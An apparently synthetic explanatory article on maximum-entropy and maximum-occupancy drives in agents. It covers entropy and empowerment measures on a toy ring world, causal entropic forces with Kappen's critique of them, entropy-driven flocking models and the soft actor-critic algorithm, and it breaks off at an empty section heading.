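# Maximum-entropy and maximum-occupancy drives: how agents behave when they maximise the variety of their future

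## Four kinds of variety an agent can maximise

Maximum-entropy and maximum-occupancy drives are rules of behaviour under which an agent acts to keep its future varied. An agent is anything that registers its situation and chooses among actions, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Variety can be its only aim, or it can have an ordinary goal as well, such as finding food or scoring points in a game.

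Most theories in economics, psychology and machine learning assume that an agent maximises some reward, and they treat varied behaviour as a means to that reward or as noise. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) collects behaviour that seems to fit this assumption badly. For example, newborns move their limbs with no evident purpose, and rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. These observations don't rule out reward maximisation, since exploring may lead to reward later. Varied behaviour also has a practical use in engineering, because a robot that has tried out much of its surroundings before being given a task may learn that task faster.

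"Variety" can mean several things here. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) implemented 24 objectives that need no outside reward and sorted them into three families: curiosity (errors or uncertainty in the agent's predictions), entropy (visits to rarely sampled states) and competency (reliable influence over outcomes). Other researchers use "entropy" for the randomness of the agent's actions, or for the spread of the paths open to it. Of two behaviours, the one that scores higher on one of these measures can score lower on another.

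### The agent and its world

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose an agent moves one cell at a time around a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Its state is the cell it occupies, and in each state it has two actions, a step clockwise and a step anticlockwise. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a firm floor, p(4|3, clockwise) = 1. On a slippery floor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, p(4|3, clockwise) = 0.9 and p(2|3, clockwise) = 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

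The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. If π(clockwise|3) = 0.7, the agent moves clockwise from cell 3 seven times in ten. A deterministic policy gives every action a probability of 0 or 1.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to each further step into the future. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if each step had a 1 in 100 chance of being its last, so its horizon is about 100 steps.

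An absorbing state is a state the agent can never leave. If cell 0 is a pit where "stay" is the only action, then p(0|0, stay) = 1, and an agent that wanders the ring at random eventually ends up there.

### Measuring uncertainty

The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), the average value of −ln p(x). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats make one bit. A fair coin has entropy ln 2 = 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a choice among eight equally likely cells has ln 8 = 2.08. Once the agent is in the pit, it has one action and one possible next state, so both entropies stay at ln 1 = 0.

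The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], measures how much a distribution P differs from another distribution Q. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the usual sense, because its value depends on the order of the distributions. If P is the 90/10 coin and Q is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 nats, and if they are swapped, it is 0.51 nats.

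Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose the agent picks its direction on the slippery floor by flipping a fair coin. The uncertainty about the next cell is 0.69 nats when the action is unknown and 0.33 when it is known, so the mutual information between action and next cell is 0.37 nats. This matches the divergence above because mutual information is an average KL divergence, as Kiefer (2025) shows in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. Here, the divergence is from the 90/10 distribution that follows each action to the 50/50 distribution that applies when the action is unknown.

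### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of state and action. If food in cell 5 gives a reward of 1, it gives the same reward on the first visit and on the thousandth. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own policy, its knowledge or the transition probabilities. A common one is −ln π(a|s), the surprise of an action under the agent's policy. This reward falls as the action becomes more likely, from 2.30 for an action taken one time in ten to 0.69 for one taken half the time and zero for one always taken. Its average over the agent's actions is the entropy of the policy.

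Moreno-Bote and colleagues call a reward intrinsic only if it depends on the policy. Even rewards inside the body, such as sugar in the mouth or electrical stimulation of a brain region, count as extrinsic, because the agent cannot change what they are worth. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) also counts rewards that depend on the transition probabilities as intrinsic. (The paper proposes the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents maximise only the variety of their future actions and states.) The difference matters for one term, −ln p(s′|s,a), the surprise of the next state. In a known and unchanging world, the average of that term is a fixed number for each state and action. An agent that maximised it alone would therefore behave like any other reward maximiser, and could act without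 any randomness.

A reward maximiser does not need randomness. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) states that in an MDP with a fixed reward function, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. To see why, let Q(s,a) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If Q is 3 for clockwise and 2 for anticlockwise, an agent that goes clockwise with probability p expects 3p + 2(1 − p), which is at most 3 because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The agent can make the same comparison in every state, and its history does not affect the result.

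This argument fails with an entropy bonus. The bonus is zero if the agent always or never goes clockwise and 0.69 if it goes clockwise half the time, so some mixture can score higher than either pure choice. With the bonus at full weight, the agent in this example scores highest, at 3.31, when it goes clockwise 73% of the time.

The result is that a reward maximiser can settle for a deterministic policy, not that it must. Moreno-Bote and colleagues go further when they write that behaviour under extrinsic reward collapses to a deterministic policy. But on a ring where every step earns a reward of 1, all policies earn the same, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages random wandering.

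The result also assumes that the agent can see its state. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state example in which the agent observes nothing. The best fixed policy without memory picks one of the two actions with probability about 0.39, and does better than always taking the same action. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) includes a case where choosing uniformly at random is best. If an agent cannot tell two cells apart but needs opposite moves in them, always making the same move will leave it stuck in one of them. Random behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent values variety.

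### Four quantities on one ring

Two agents move around the ring. One always steps clockwise, and the other flips a fair coin before each step. The floor is firm for now.

Action entropy is the entropy of the policy in the present state, H(A|s). It is 0 for the clockwise walker and ln 2 = 0.69 nats for the coin-flipper.

Path entropy covers the whole future. Over n steps the coin-flipper has 2ⁿ equally likely paths, which gives an entropy of n ln 2, or 0.69 nats a step. The clockwise walker has a single path and an entropy of zero. In general each step of a path adds the entropy of the action and the entropy of the next state given that action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues weight the two parts and discount them:

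V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ) ], starting from s₀ = s,

where α is the action weight and β the state weight. This is action-state path entropy. On the firm floor the state term vanishes, and with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 the coin-flipper's total is 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9 nats. It may look as if path entropy were only action entropy added up, and on this ring it is. Where cells differ, though, an agent that maximises the sum can accept a forced move now, with no action entropy at all, because it leads to a place with more choices later.

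State-visitation entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states, regardless of the order in which it visits them. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the distribution of the state at one particular step from the distribution over all steps together, and maximises the entropy of the second. The two entropies differ for the clockwise walker. If we know where it started, we know exactly where it is at step 1,000, so the entropy at that step is zero. Over a long run it spends an eighth of its time in each cell, so its visitation entropy is ln 8 = 2.08 nats, the maximum for eight cells.

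The coin-flipper's visitation entropy also reaches ln 8 in the long run, although its entropy at any single late step is only about ln 4, because it alternates between odd and even cells. It takes 28 steps on average to visit every cell, while the deterministic clockwise walker takes 7. Discounting favours early steps and so gives the clockwise walker the higher visitation entropy. At γ = 0.9, counting from the starting cell, it has 2.05 nats against the coin-flipper's 2.00. An agent that maximises visitation entropy may therefore not need to act randomly.

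Empowerment measures an agent's control as the largest possible mutual information between its next actions and the state or observation that follows. For a single step, this is the maximum of I(A;S′|s) over all ways of choosing the action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential. On the firm ring, the two actions lead to different cells, so for both agents the maximum in every cell is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, reached when both actions are equally likely.

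The clockwise walker, which never turns round, scores as high as the coin-flipper because empowerment is a maximum over all action distributions, whichever one the agent actually follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the best action distribution is only a device for scoring the state and doesn't predict what the agent will do. Belikov (2026) makes the same point in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* and separates empowerment from the mutual information under the agent's actual policy, which is 0 for the clockwise walker and ln 2 for the coin-flipper. An agent can raise this mutual information by changing its habits in a given cell, but to gain empowerment it has to move somewhere else or change the world around it.

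On the slippery floor the quantities come further apart. The values below are in nats, with both weights α and β set to 1.

| Quantity | Always clockwise, firm floor | Fair coin, firm floor | Always clockwise, slippery floor | Fair coin, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, per step | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Action-state path entropy, per step | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Visitation entropy, long run | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
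| One-step empowerment of each cell | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Slipping adds 0.33 nats a step to path entropy and reduces empowerment by the same amount. This gives an agent that values unpredictable outcomes a reason to seek out a slippery floor, and one that values control a reason to leave it. Somebody watching the coin-flipper from above could not tell which floor it was on, because its next cell is a fair toss on both. The extra path entropy comes from the mismatch between what the agent chose and where it landed.

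An agent can also have no control even when its action entropy is high. If we rewire the firm ring so that both actions move the agent clockwise, and it chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, its action entropy is still 0.69 nats and its visitation entropy is still 2.08 nats. Its empowerment is zero, though, because its choice doesn't affect where it goes.

Path entropy is also easier to compute than empowerment because it adds up over steps, so an agent can compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. For example, two steps of coin-flipping give a path entropy of 2 ln 2 = 1.39 nats. Empowerment doesn't add up this way. Two steps from any cell can end in only three places (two cells to either side, or back at the start), so two-step empowerment is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue more generally that the mutual information between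 a path of actions and a path of states is not the sum of its parts.

### Which case uses which quantity

The earliest case covers causal entropic forces, which push a physical system towards states with a high entropy of paths over a fixed time. Soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm, adds action entropy to an extrinsic reward. The two cases on the maximum occupancy principle use action-state path entropy. State-visitation entropy and empowerment have one case each. The case with two uncertain food sources comes from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which compares path entropy with empowerment and with expected free energy. Expected free energy, which an agent minimises, combines distance from preferred outcomes with the expected ambiguity of observations. The alarm environment comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), which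 examines what an agent learns by seeking variety and analyses state-visitation entropy in a three-state MDP.

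## Causal entropic forces: the pole that balances itself

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can coil up in many ways but lie straight in only a few. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the arrangements open to the system, and ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (*Physical Review Letters*, 2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the formula but replaced the entropy of present arrangements with the entropy of possible futures. They presented the new force as a first step towards a physical link between intelligence and entropy, because simulated objects subject to it did things that look clever, such as balancing a pole.

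### A force towards more possible futures

Take a system in state x(0), and let its ordinary forces and random disturbances move it for a time τ, the horizon. It could follow many paths x(t), some likelier than others. Causal path entropy is the entropy of these paths:

S(x(0), τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

The integral runs over all paths that start from x(0). Boltzmann's constant k only converts nats into physical units, and the examples below leave it out. The causal entropic force is F = T∇S, where the gradient is taken with respect to the starting state. T sets the strength of the force and is no longer the temperature of anything in the system. The only free parameters are T and τ.

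Unlike action-state path entropy, this quantity doesn't depend on a policy. The paths are those the system would take under random kicks, and the entropic force is added separately.

For their simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer divided time into short steps. In each step, a heat bath at temperature Tr gives every forced part of the system a random kick f from a bell curve centred on zero. They derived that the force is then

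F = −(2T/Tr) ∫ f(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where f(0) is the first kick on each path. In other words, the force is an average of all possible first kicks, in which a kick counts for more if more varied paths follow it. If a kick to the left opens up many futures and a kick to the right only a few, the force points left. It vanishes if the laws of motion are the same everywhere, if the horizon shrinks to zero or if nothing is random.

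A program has to work out the possible futures at each moment and add the resulting force to the simulated motion, because ordinary mechanics doesn't supply it. A pole on a real cart would keep hanging down unless a controller did the same calculation.

### A box, a pole and two puzzles

In the simplest of the four simulated systems, the causal entropic force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute this to the centre's distance from the walls, which lets random motion starting there take the most varied paths. Under plain diffusion, the particle's average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it began.

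The second system is a pole hinged to a cart, with the pole hanging down at the start. Although the force acted only on the cart, the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with small wobbles that resemble the sway of a standing person. The proposed explanation is that an upright pole needs little energy to reach any other angle. A pole that whirled round would pass through every angle too, but it would keep turning the same way, so its range of angular momenta would be narrower. The behaviour appeared only with a force strong enough to lift the pole and a horizon longer than the time the pole needs to swing through a half circle under gravity. (Empowerment also favours the upright pole, while an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle keeps it swinging.)

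The third system imitates tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal, and the force acts only on this disc. One small disc lies inside a tube that is too narrow for the large disc, and another, which could serve as a tool, lies outside. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the released disc directly.

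The fourth simulation imitates experiments in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope together to reach an object. Two discs represent the animals and sit in separate compartments, each with a light "handle" disc. A string joins the handles and runs round a bar that carries a target disc. Each animal disc follows its own causal entropic force, and the two start at different heights, so a badly timed push by one would pull the string out of the other's reach. The discs first lined up and then pushed down on the handles together, which brought the target within reach of both.

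Wissner-Gross and Freer say that, to the best of their knowledge, no simple physical process had passed such animal tests before. But some of the success comes from how they set up the puzzles. They measure the variety of paths over all moving parts, including those the force doesn't act on. A loose object adds much more variety than one stuck in a tube, so freeing it raises the entropy almost by definition. In the rope puzzle, they chose masses and drag so that pulling together would work far better than pulling alone. The letter shows only a few snapshots of each puzzle and gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the behaviour is.

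### Five cells in a row

A smaller example shows where the force comes from. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and we look two steps ahead. The result depends on what happens at the walls.

If steps into a wall are forbidden, the walker has only one move in an end cell. From cell 1 it can take two paths, 1-2-1 and 1-2-3. From cell 2 it has three: 2-1-2, 2-3-2 and 2-3-4. From the centre it has four. The path entropy therefore rises from the ends to the middle, and the force points to the centre, as it did for the particle in the box.

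Now suppose that a walker that steps into a wall stays where it is. The paths from cell 1 are 1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1 and 1-2-3, and every other cell also has four. All of these paths are equally likely, so the path entropy is the same everywhere and there is no force. A walker in cell 1 still can't get as far to the left as one in cell 3, but path entropy doesn't measure how far the paths go.

A third possibility is that the walker falls off the end of the row and we drop its path from the sum. Each path has a probability of 1/4.

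| At the wall | From an end cell | From its neighbour | From the centre | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the wall forbidden | 2 paths, 0.69 nats | 3 paths, 1.04 nats | 4 paths, 1.39 nats | Towards the centre |
| Walker stays put | 4 paths, 1.39 nats | 4 paths, 1.39 nats | 4 paths, 1.39 nats | None |
| Walker falls off, path dropped | 2 of 4 paths, 0.69 nats | 3 of 4 paths, 1.04 nats | 4 of 4 paths, 1.39 nats | Towards the centre |

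(With forbidden steps, the value for the neighbouring cell is 1.04 and not ln 3 = 1.10, because the path through the end cell has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.)

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018) argues in *Comment* that the systems in the letter are like those in the second row of the table, so the force on them should be zero.

His argument relies on path entropy adding up over steps, as it did on the ring, if the next state depends only on the present one. If the random part of each step follows a bell curve with variance ν, each step in one dimension contributes ½ ln(2πν) + ½ nats, or 1.42 nats for ν = 1. Gravity, springs and other ordinary forces shift the centre of the bell curve but don't change its width. If ν is the same in every state, the path entropy is the same from any starting point (14.2 nats over ten steps for ν = 1), so the gradient is zero, however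 short the steps are. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) contains the same result in a different setting. When the size of the random fluctuations doesn't depend on the state, that size alone determines the entropy of the paths.

In the cart-and-pole system, an upright pole has no more path entropy than a hanging one. Path entropy is the sum of the uncertainties in the pole's next position, given where it was a moment before, and these uncertainties are the same in both cases. Two upright poles given slightly different kicks soon end up far apart, while two hanging poles stay close together, but this difference doesn't affect path entropy.

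Treating time as continuous doesn't avoid the problem. Kappen shows that the path entropy then has no finite value. The variance of each step shrinks as the step gets shorter, and the entropy of a continuous quantity becomes negative when its distribution is narrow enough. With ν = 1 per unit of time, the path entropy over one unit is about −88 nats for steps of 0.01 and about −31,900 nats for steps of 0.0001, and it keeps falling as the steps get shorter. A KL divergence between the actual motion and some reference motion would stay finite. It can also differ from state to state, so its gradient could produce a force. But the force would depend on the reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

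Kappen discusses two exceptions to the objection. The first is walls that absorb the system, as in the last row of the table. Such walls could account for the particle in the box, but he notes that all the examples in the letter use elastic collisions. Elastic walls correspond to staying put, because a walker that bounces off the outer edge of cell 1 ends up back in cell 1. Wissner-Gross and Freer write that paths outside the allowed region have probability zero, but this doesn't settle whether the walls absorb the system. It is true whether the program discards such paths or the walls turn every path back before it gets out.

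The second exception is a partly observable system. Suppose that blocked walkers stay put and an observer sees only whether the walker is in the centre cell. Over two steps, the observations have an entropy of 0.56 nats if the walker starts in an end cell and 0.69 nats if it starts in any of the other three. Hiding part of the state makes the entropy depend on the starting point, even though the steps are as random as before. Kappen accepts that something similar may explain the tool and rope puzzles, but not the box or the pole. He adds that the letter doesn't mention hidden states as a requirement.

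Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply, and independent replication attempts seem scarce. A programmer's reimplementation of the box experiment, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Causal Entropic Forces*, doesn't reliably reproduce the result. According to its documentation, this is due to an error in the code, so the failure is weak evidence either way.

The objection is mathematically correct. For the box with elastic walls and for the pole, the force as defined should be zero, so something else must produce the simulated behaviour. One conjecture is that the program estimated path entropy from a limited sample of paths. Such an estimate has to treat nearby paths as alike, and paths from an upright pole spread apart quickly, so they would look more varied. The estimated quantity would then no longer be causal path entropy, because it would depend on how finely the program distinguishes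 paths. The general idea of a force towards more possible futures still holds where the randomness differs between states, where walls remove paths or where part of the state is hidden.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, separately objected that he had already published the main relations between force and entropy in 2004.

### Groups that keep their options open

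Later work on groups largely avoids the objection, because it counts something other than the exact paths of a system under uniform noise.

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, consider a group of agents facing two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but the agents don't know which is which. If door A leads to four, spreading the agents evenly over the five final paths sends each agent through A with probability 4/5. If door B does, that probability is 1/5. Averaging over the two cases gives eight agents a 17% chance of all choosing the same door, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. The agents are more likely to stick together, even without knowing which door is better, because the model assumes that they all face the same unknown future.

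In the general version, the options behind each door branch at random. If there are no dead ends, an agent that sees A others at one door and B at the other picks the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). With three agents at one door and one at the other, it picks the busier door with probability 67%. Possible dead ends make agreement more likely. The rule is a form of Weber's law, under which responses depend on proportions. Mann and Garnett cite support for it from insects, fish and humans, although other studies found less linear responses. They don't simulate moving animals or cover groups with conflicting preferences, and they see no clear reason why an individual would want more path entropy. In their model, entropy represents an observer's ignorance about the future, so the results don't show that animals have a drive towards variety.

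Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, gave their agents a drive to maximise the variety of their future views. Fifty discs move on an endless plane, and each has a ring of 40 sensors that register whether another disc is in view. At every step, a disc can go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It looks four steps ahead, assumes that the others will keep going straight, and picks the move that leads to the largest number of distinct views.

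Each first move leads to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 future positions. Collisions aside, this number is the same wherever the disc is, so counting movement paths would give the disc no reason to prefer any move, just as on the row where blocked walkers stay put. The number of distinct views does depend on the disc's location. A disc far from the group sees almost the same thing from all 156 positions, while one inside the group sees something new after nearly every turn.

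The discs formed a compact flock moving in one direction. On a scale where 1 means that all discs head exactly the same way, its alignment was about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. This order is compatible with seeking variety, because each disc seeks variety in its future views, not in the flock's present arrangement. Charlesworth and Turner also report collision rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than in a control. This result is less surprising than the alignment, because a disc stops counting views along any path once it expects a collision.

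Discs drift away from the flock more often when their horizons are shorter, and a group that starts out too scattered breaks into smaller flocks. The assumption that others go straight also matters, although Charlesworth and Turner found two alternative assumptions under which the alignment the discs expect matches the alignment they produce. To show that an animal wouldn't need to search through all these futures, they trained a neural network on 10 million of the discs' decisions. The network closely imitated the flock using only a disc's speed and its current and previous views.

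*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) replaced the number of distinct views with their entropy. The formula pools the views from all positions on all imagined paths and ignores their order, so despite the name, the measure is closer to state-visitation entropy than to causal path entropy. Depending on speed and turning angle, the agents formed aligned flocks, disordered swarms or rotating groups. Small errors in an agent's forecasts of the others' movements made the flock more orderly, and order was highest when the errors were 5 to 7 degrees per step. Turner suggests that this much error makes the forecasts more accurate, because real flock members wobble by a similar amount. Alignment broke down when forecast errors reached about 45 degrees, or when noise in the movements themselves reached about 12 degrees.

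Other models suggest that the group's behaviour depends on the exact objective and on what agents share. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, simulated agents that explore by sampling possible trajectories. When these agents exchange information, the group undergoes a transition between order and disorder. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents that each maximise their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. That model also uses continuous movements instead of a few fixed moves, so the objective may not be the only reason the agents form two bands rather than a single flock.

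Groups can organise themselves even when no member looks ahead. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) placed random walkers on a square grid and made them stop whenever they touched at least two others. The walkers formed long chains, and a connected cluster spanned the grid once they filled about 46% of the sites, compared with 59% for walkers placed at random and never moved. Andrecut attributes this to an entropic force, because the entropy of the neighbourhoods around empty sites peaks at the same density. The stopping rule alone may explain the clustering, since walkers that stop on contact will pile up anyway. Either way, these walkers don't maximise path entropy, so clustering alone is poor evidence that a group's members are keeping their options open.

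## Soft actor-critic: adding action entropy to a reward

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, some widely used methods keep the ordinary goal and add a bonus for varied actions. The agent then maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ) ) ],

where r is an extrinsic reward and α is the action weight. At α = 0 the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser, and as α grows the reward matters less. Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for this objective. Haarnoja, Zhou, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The mathematics behind it is older, and one strand comes from a different problem, which is how to work out what somebody wants by watching them.

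### Causal entropy

Suppose a driver takes the fast road nine times in ten and the scenic road otherwise. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from such behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same observations. To resolve this ambiguity, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proposed choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy over actions among all those that match the driver's average behaviour.

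Maximum-entropy inference assumes as little as possible beyond the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also describes a formal justification, framed as a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The maximum-entropy guess has the smallest expected log loss in this game. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) argues that the causal version needs further justification.

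Causal entropy is the discounted sum of the action entropies, each given the state at that moment:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ γᵗ H(Aₜ|Sₜ).

This is action-state path entropy with α = 1 and β = 0. Each action may depend only on what the agent has seen so far. This restriction changes the result when the world is random, as the coin-flipper on the eight-cell ring shows.

We can partly infer the agent's choices from its whole route. If it moved from cell 3 to cell 4 on the slippery floor, there is a 0.9 probability that it chose clockwise, so the entropy of its actions given the whole sequence of states is only 0.33 nats a step. On the firm floor this entropy is zero, because every move reveals the choice, even though the agent flipped a coin each time. Causal entropy is 0.69 nats a step on both floors, since the agent doesn't know where it will land when it chooses.

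The entropy of states and actions together has the opposite fault, because it includes the 0.33 nats a step that come from the slippery floor. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this part "bonus entropy", and causal entropy leaves it out. (The maximum occupancy principle puts it back whenever β is above zero.)

Gleave and Toyer use an example from Ziebart's thesis to show what can go wrong without the causal restriction. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path. It can also try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 otherwise. An earlier maximum-entropy method, if applied when outcomes are random, weights each path by its probability times the exponential of its total reward. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of 2.72, the lucky shortcut 1.36 and the unlucky one almost nothing. The model then predicts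 that the agent will take the shortcut a third of the time but almost never end up in the bad state, which no policy can achieve.

Under causal entropy, we average over an action's outcomes before taking the exponential. The shortcut has an average value of −49.5, so the agent takes it with a probability of about 10⁻²².

### The softmax policy and the soft value

The only constraint on the driver is that p, the probability of taking the fast road, equals 0.9. To maximise the entropy H(p) under this constraint, we add a penalty weight θ and maximise H(p) + θ(p − 0.9). Setting the derivative to zero gives p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), so the constraint requires θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. We can read θ as a reward for taking the fast road. A driver who took it 73% of the time would have a θ of about 1.

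Gleave and Toyer show that, with many states, the same steps lead to one penalty weight for each feature of the behaviour. To find the weights, an algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's average features with the driver's and raises the weight of any feature that the driver shows more often.

The general form of the policy follows from a single decision. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, including everything that comes later. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) that add up to 1 and maximise

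Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a).

At the maximum, Q(a) − α ln π(a) must be the same for every action. If it were higher for one action, moving a little probability to that action would raise the total. Solving for π gives the softmax policy,

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. If we put this policy back into the objective, the total comes to

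V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α).

This is the soft value of the state. It is close to the largest Q when α is small, and it grows with the number of good actions. With α = 1 and the earlier values of 3 for clockwise and 2 for anticlockwise, the two formulas give the same 73% and 3.31 as before.

Over many steps, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], so the soft value of a state affects the values of the states that can lead to it. If γ is below 1, applying the two formulas repeatedly to all states converges to a single set of values.

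### One road that pays and four that don't

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch is a single road with a reward of 1. The right branch leads to a junction with four roads, each with a reward of 0. The soft value of the left branch is 1 + α ln 1 = 1, and that of the right branch is α ln 4 ≈ 1.39α. The right branch is worth more once α exceeds 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.72.

The agent doesn't switch all at once, because its choice at the fork is also a softmax.

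| Action weight α | Chance of the paying road | Chance of each other road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 29% | 18% |

A landslide on one of the four roads removes a quarter of an agent's options at that junction. If it blocks the rewarded road, an agent that always took that road loses every trip. An agent with α = 1 takes the rewarded road on 40% of its trips, so it loses only those. But because its average reward equals its chance of taking that road, it earns only 0.40 a trip when there is no landslide.

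The result also depends on how we count actions. If we divide the rewarded road into four lanes and treat each as a separate action, the left branch is worth 1 + α ln 4 and is better at every α. The formula adds α ln 4 even though a landslide that covers the whole road would block all four lanes.

### How soft actor-critic learns the soft value

In a small MDP, a program can compute the sum over actions directly. A robot's actions, such as the torque at each joint, are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral that is hard to compute. The robot's transition probabilities are also unknown.

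Soft actor-critic avoids both problems with two kinds of neural network. The actor represents the policy, and for each state it outputs the centre and width of a bell curve from which the agent draws an action. The critic estimates Q. The settings below come from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), which used a standard version of the algorithm.

1. The agent acts and stores each step (state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that holds a million steps.
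2. The program draws 256 stored steps at random. For each one, it draws a fresh action a′ that the current actor would take in the next state s′.
3. It computes a target value, y = r + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′) ]. There are two critics, and it uses the lower of their two estimates, which guards against overestimation.
4. It adjusts both critics so that their estimates of Q(s,a) move closer to y.
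5. It adjusts the actor to reduce α ln π(a|s) − Q(s,a), averaged over the actor's own actions. This moves the policy closer to the softmax policy in KL divergence.
6. The targets in step 3 come from slow-moving copies of the critics, which move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics after each update. This keeps the targets from jumping about.

One sampled action can replace a sum over all actions because, under the softmax policy, Q(a) − α ln π(a) is the same for every action and equals the soft value. In the example with values of 3 and 2, clockwise gives 3 − ln 0.73 = 3.31 and anticlockwise gives 2 − ln 0.27 = 3.31. As the actor gets closer to the softmax policy, the estimate from a single sample gets closer to the exact soft value.

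Because the program draws a′ afresh, it can also learn from steps that an older version of the policy took. But the bell curve limits what the actor can represent. If good actions lie far to the left and far to the right, with bad ones in between, a single bell curve must either cover only one side or cover the bad actions too.

The algorithm's behaviour also depends on the size of α. Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 0.2 in their main experiments, while many programs adjust it automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level. One of the maximum-occupancy studies sets the reward to zero, so the same algorithm maximises action entropy alone.

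Action entropy offers limited help when rewards are far away, because random moves tend to cancel out. In *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, Park and Lee (2026) tested simulated robots that got a reward only after reaching a distant position. On a two-legged walker, soft actor-critic failed to learn effectively with any of four existing exploration bonuses. With Park and Lee's bonus, which rewards states at the edge of the explored region, it reached an average return of 706.

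### What the robustness theorem covers

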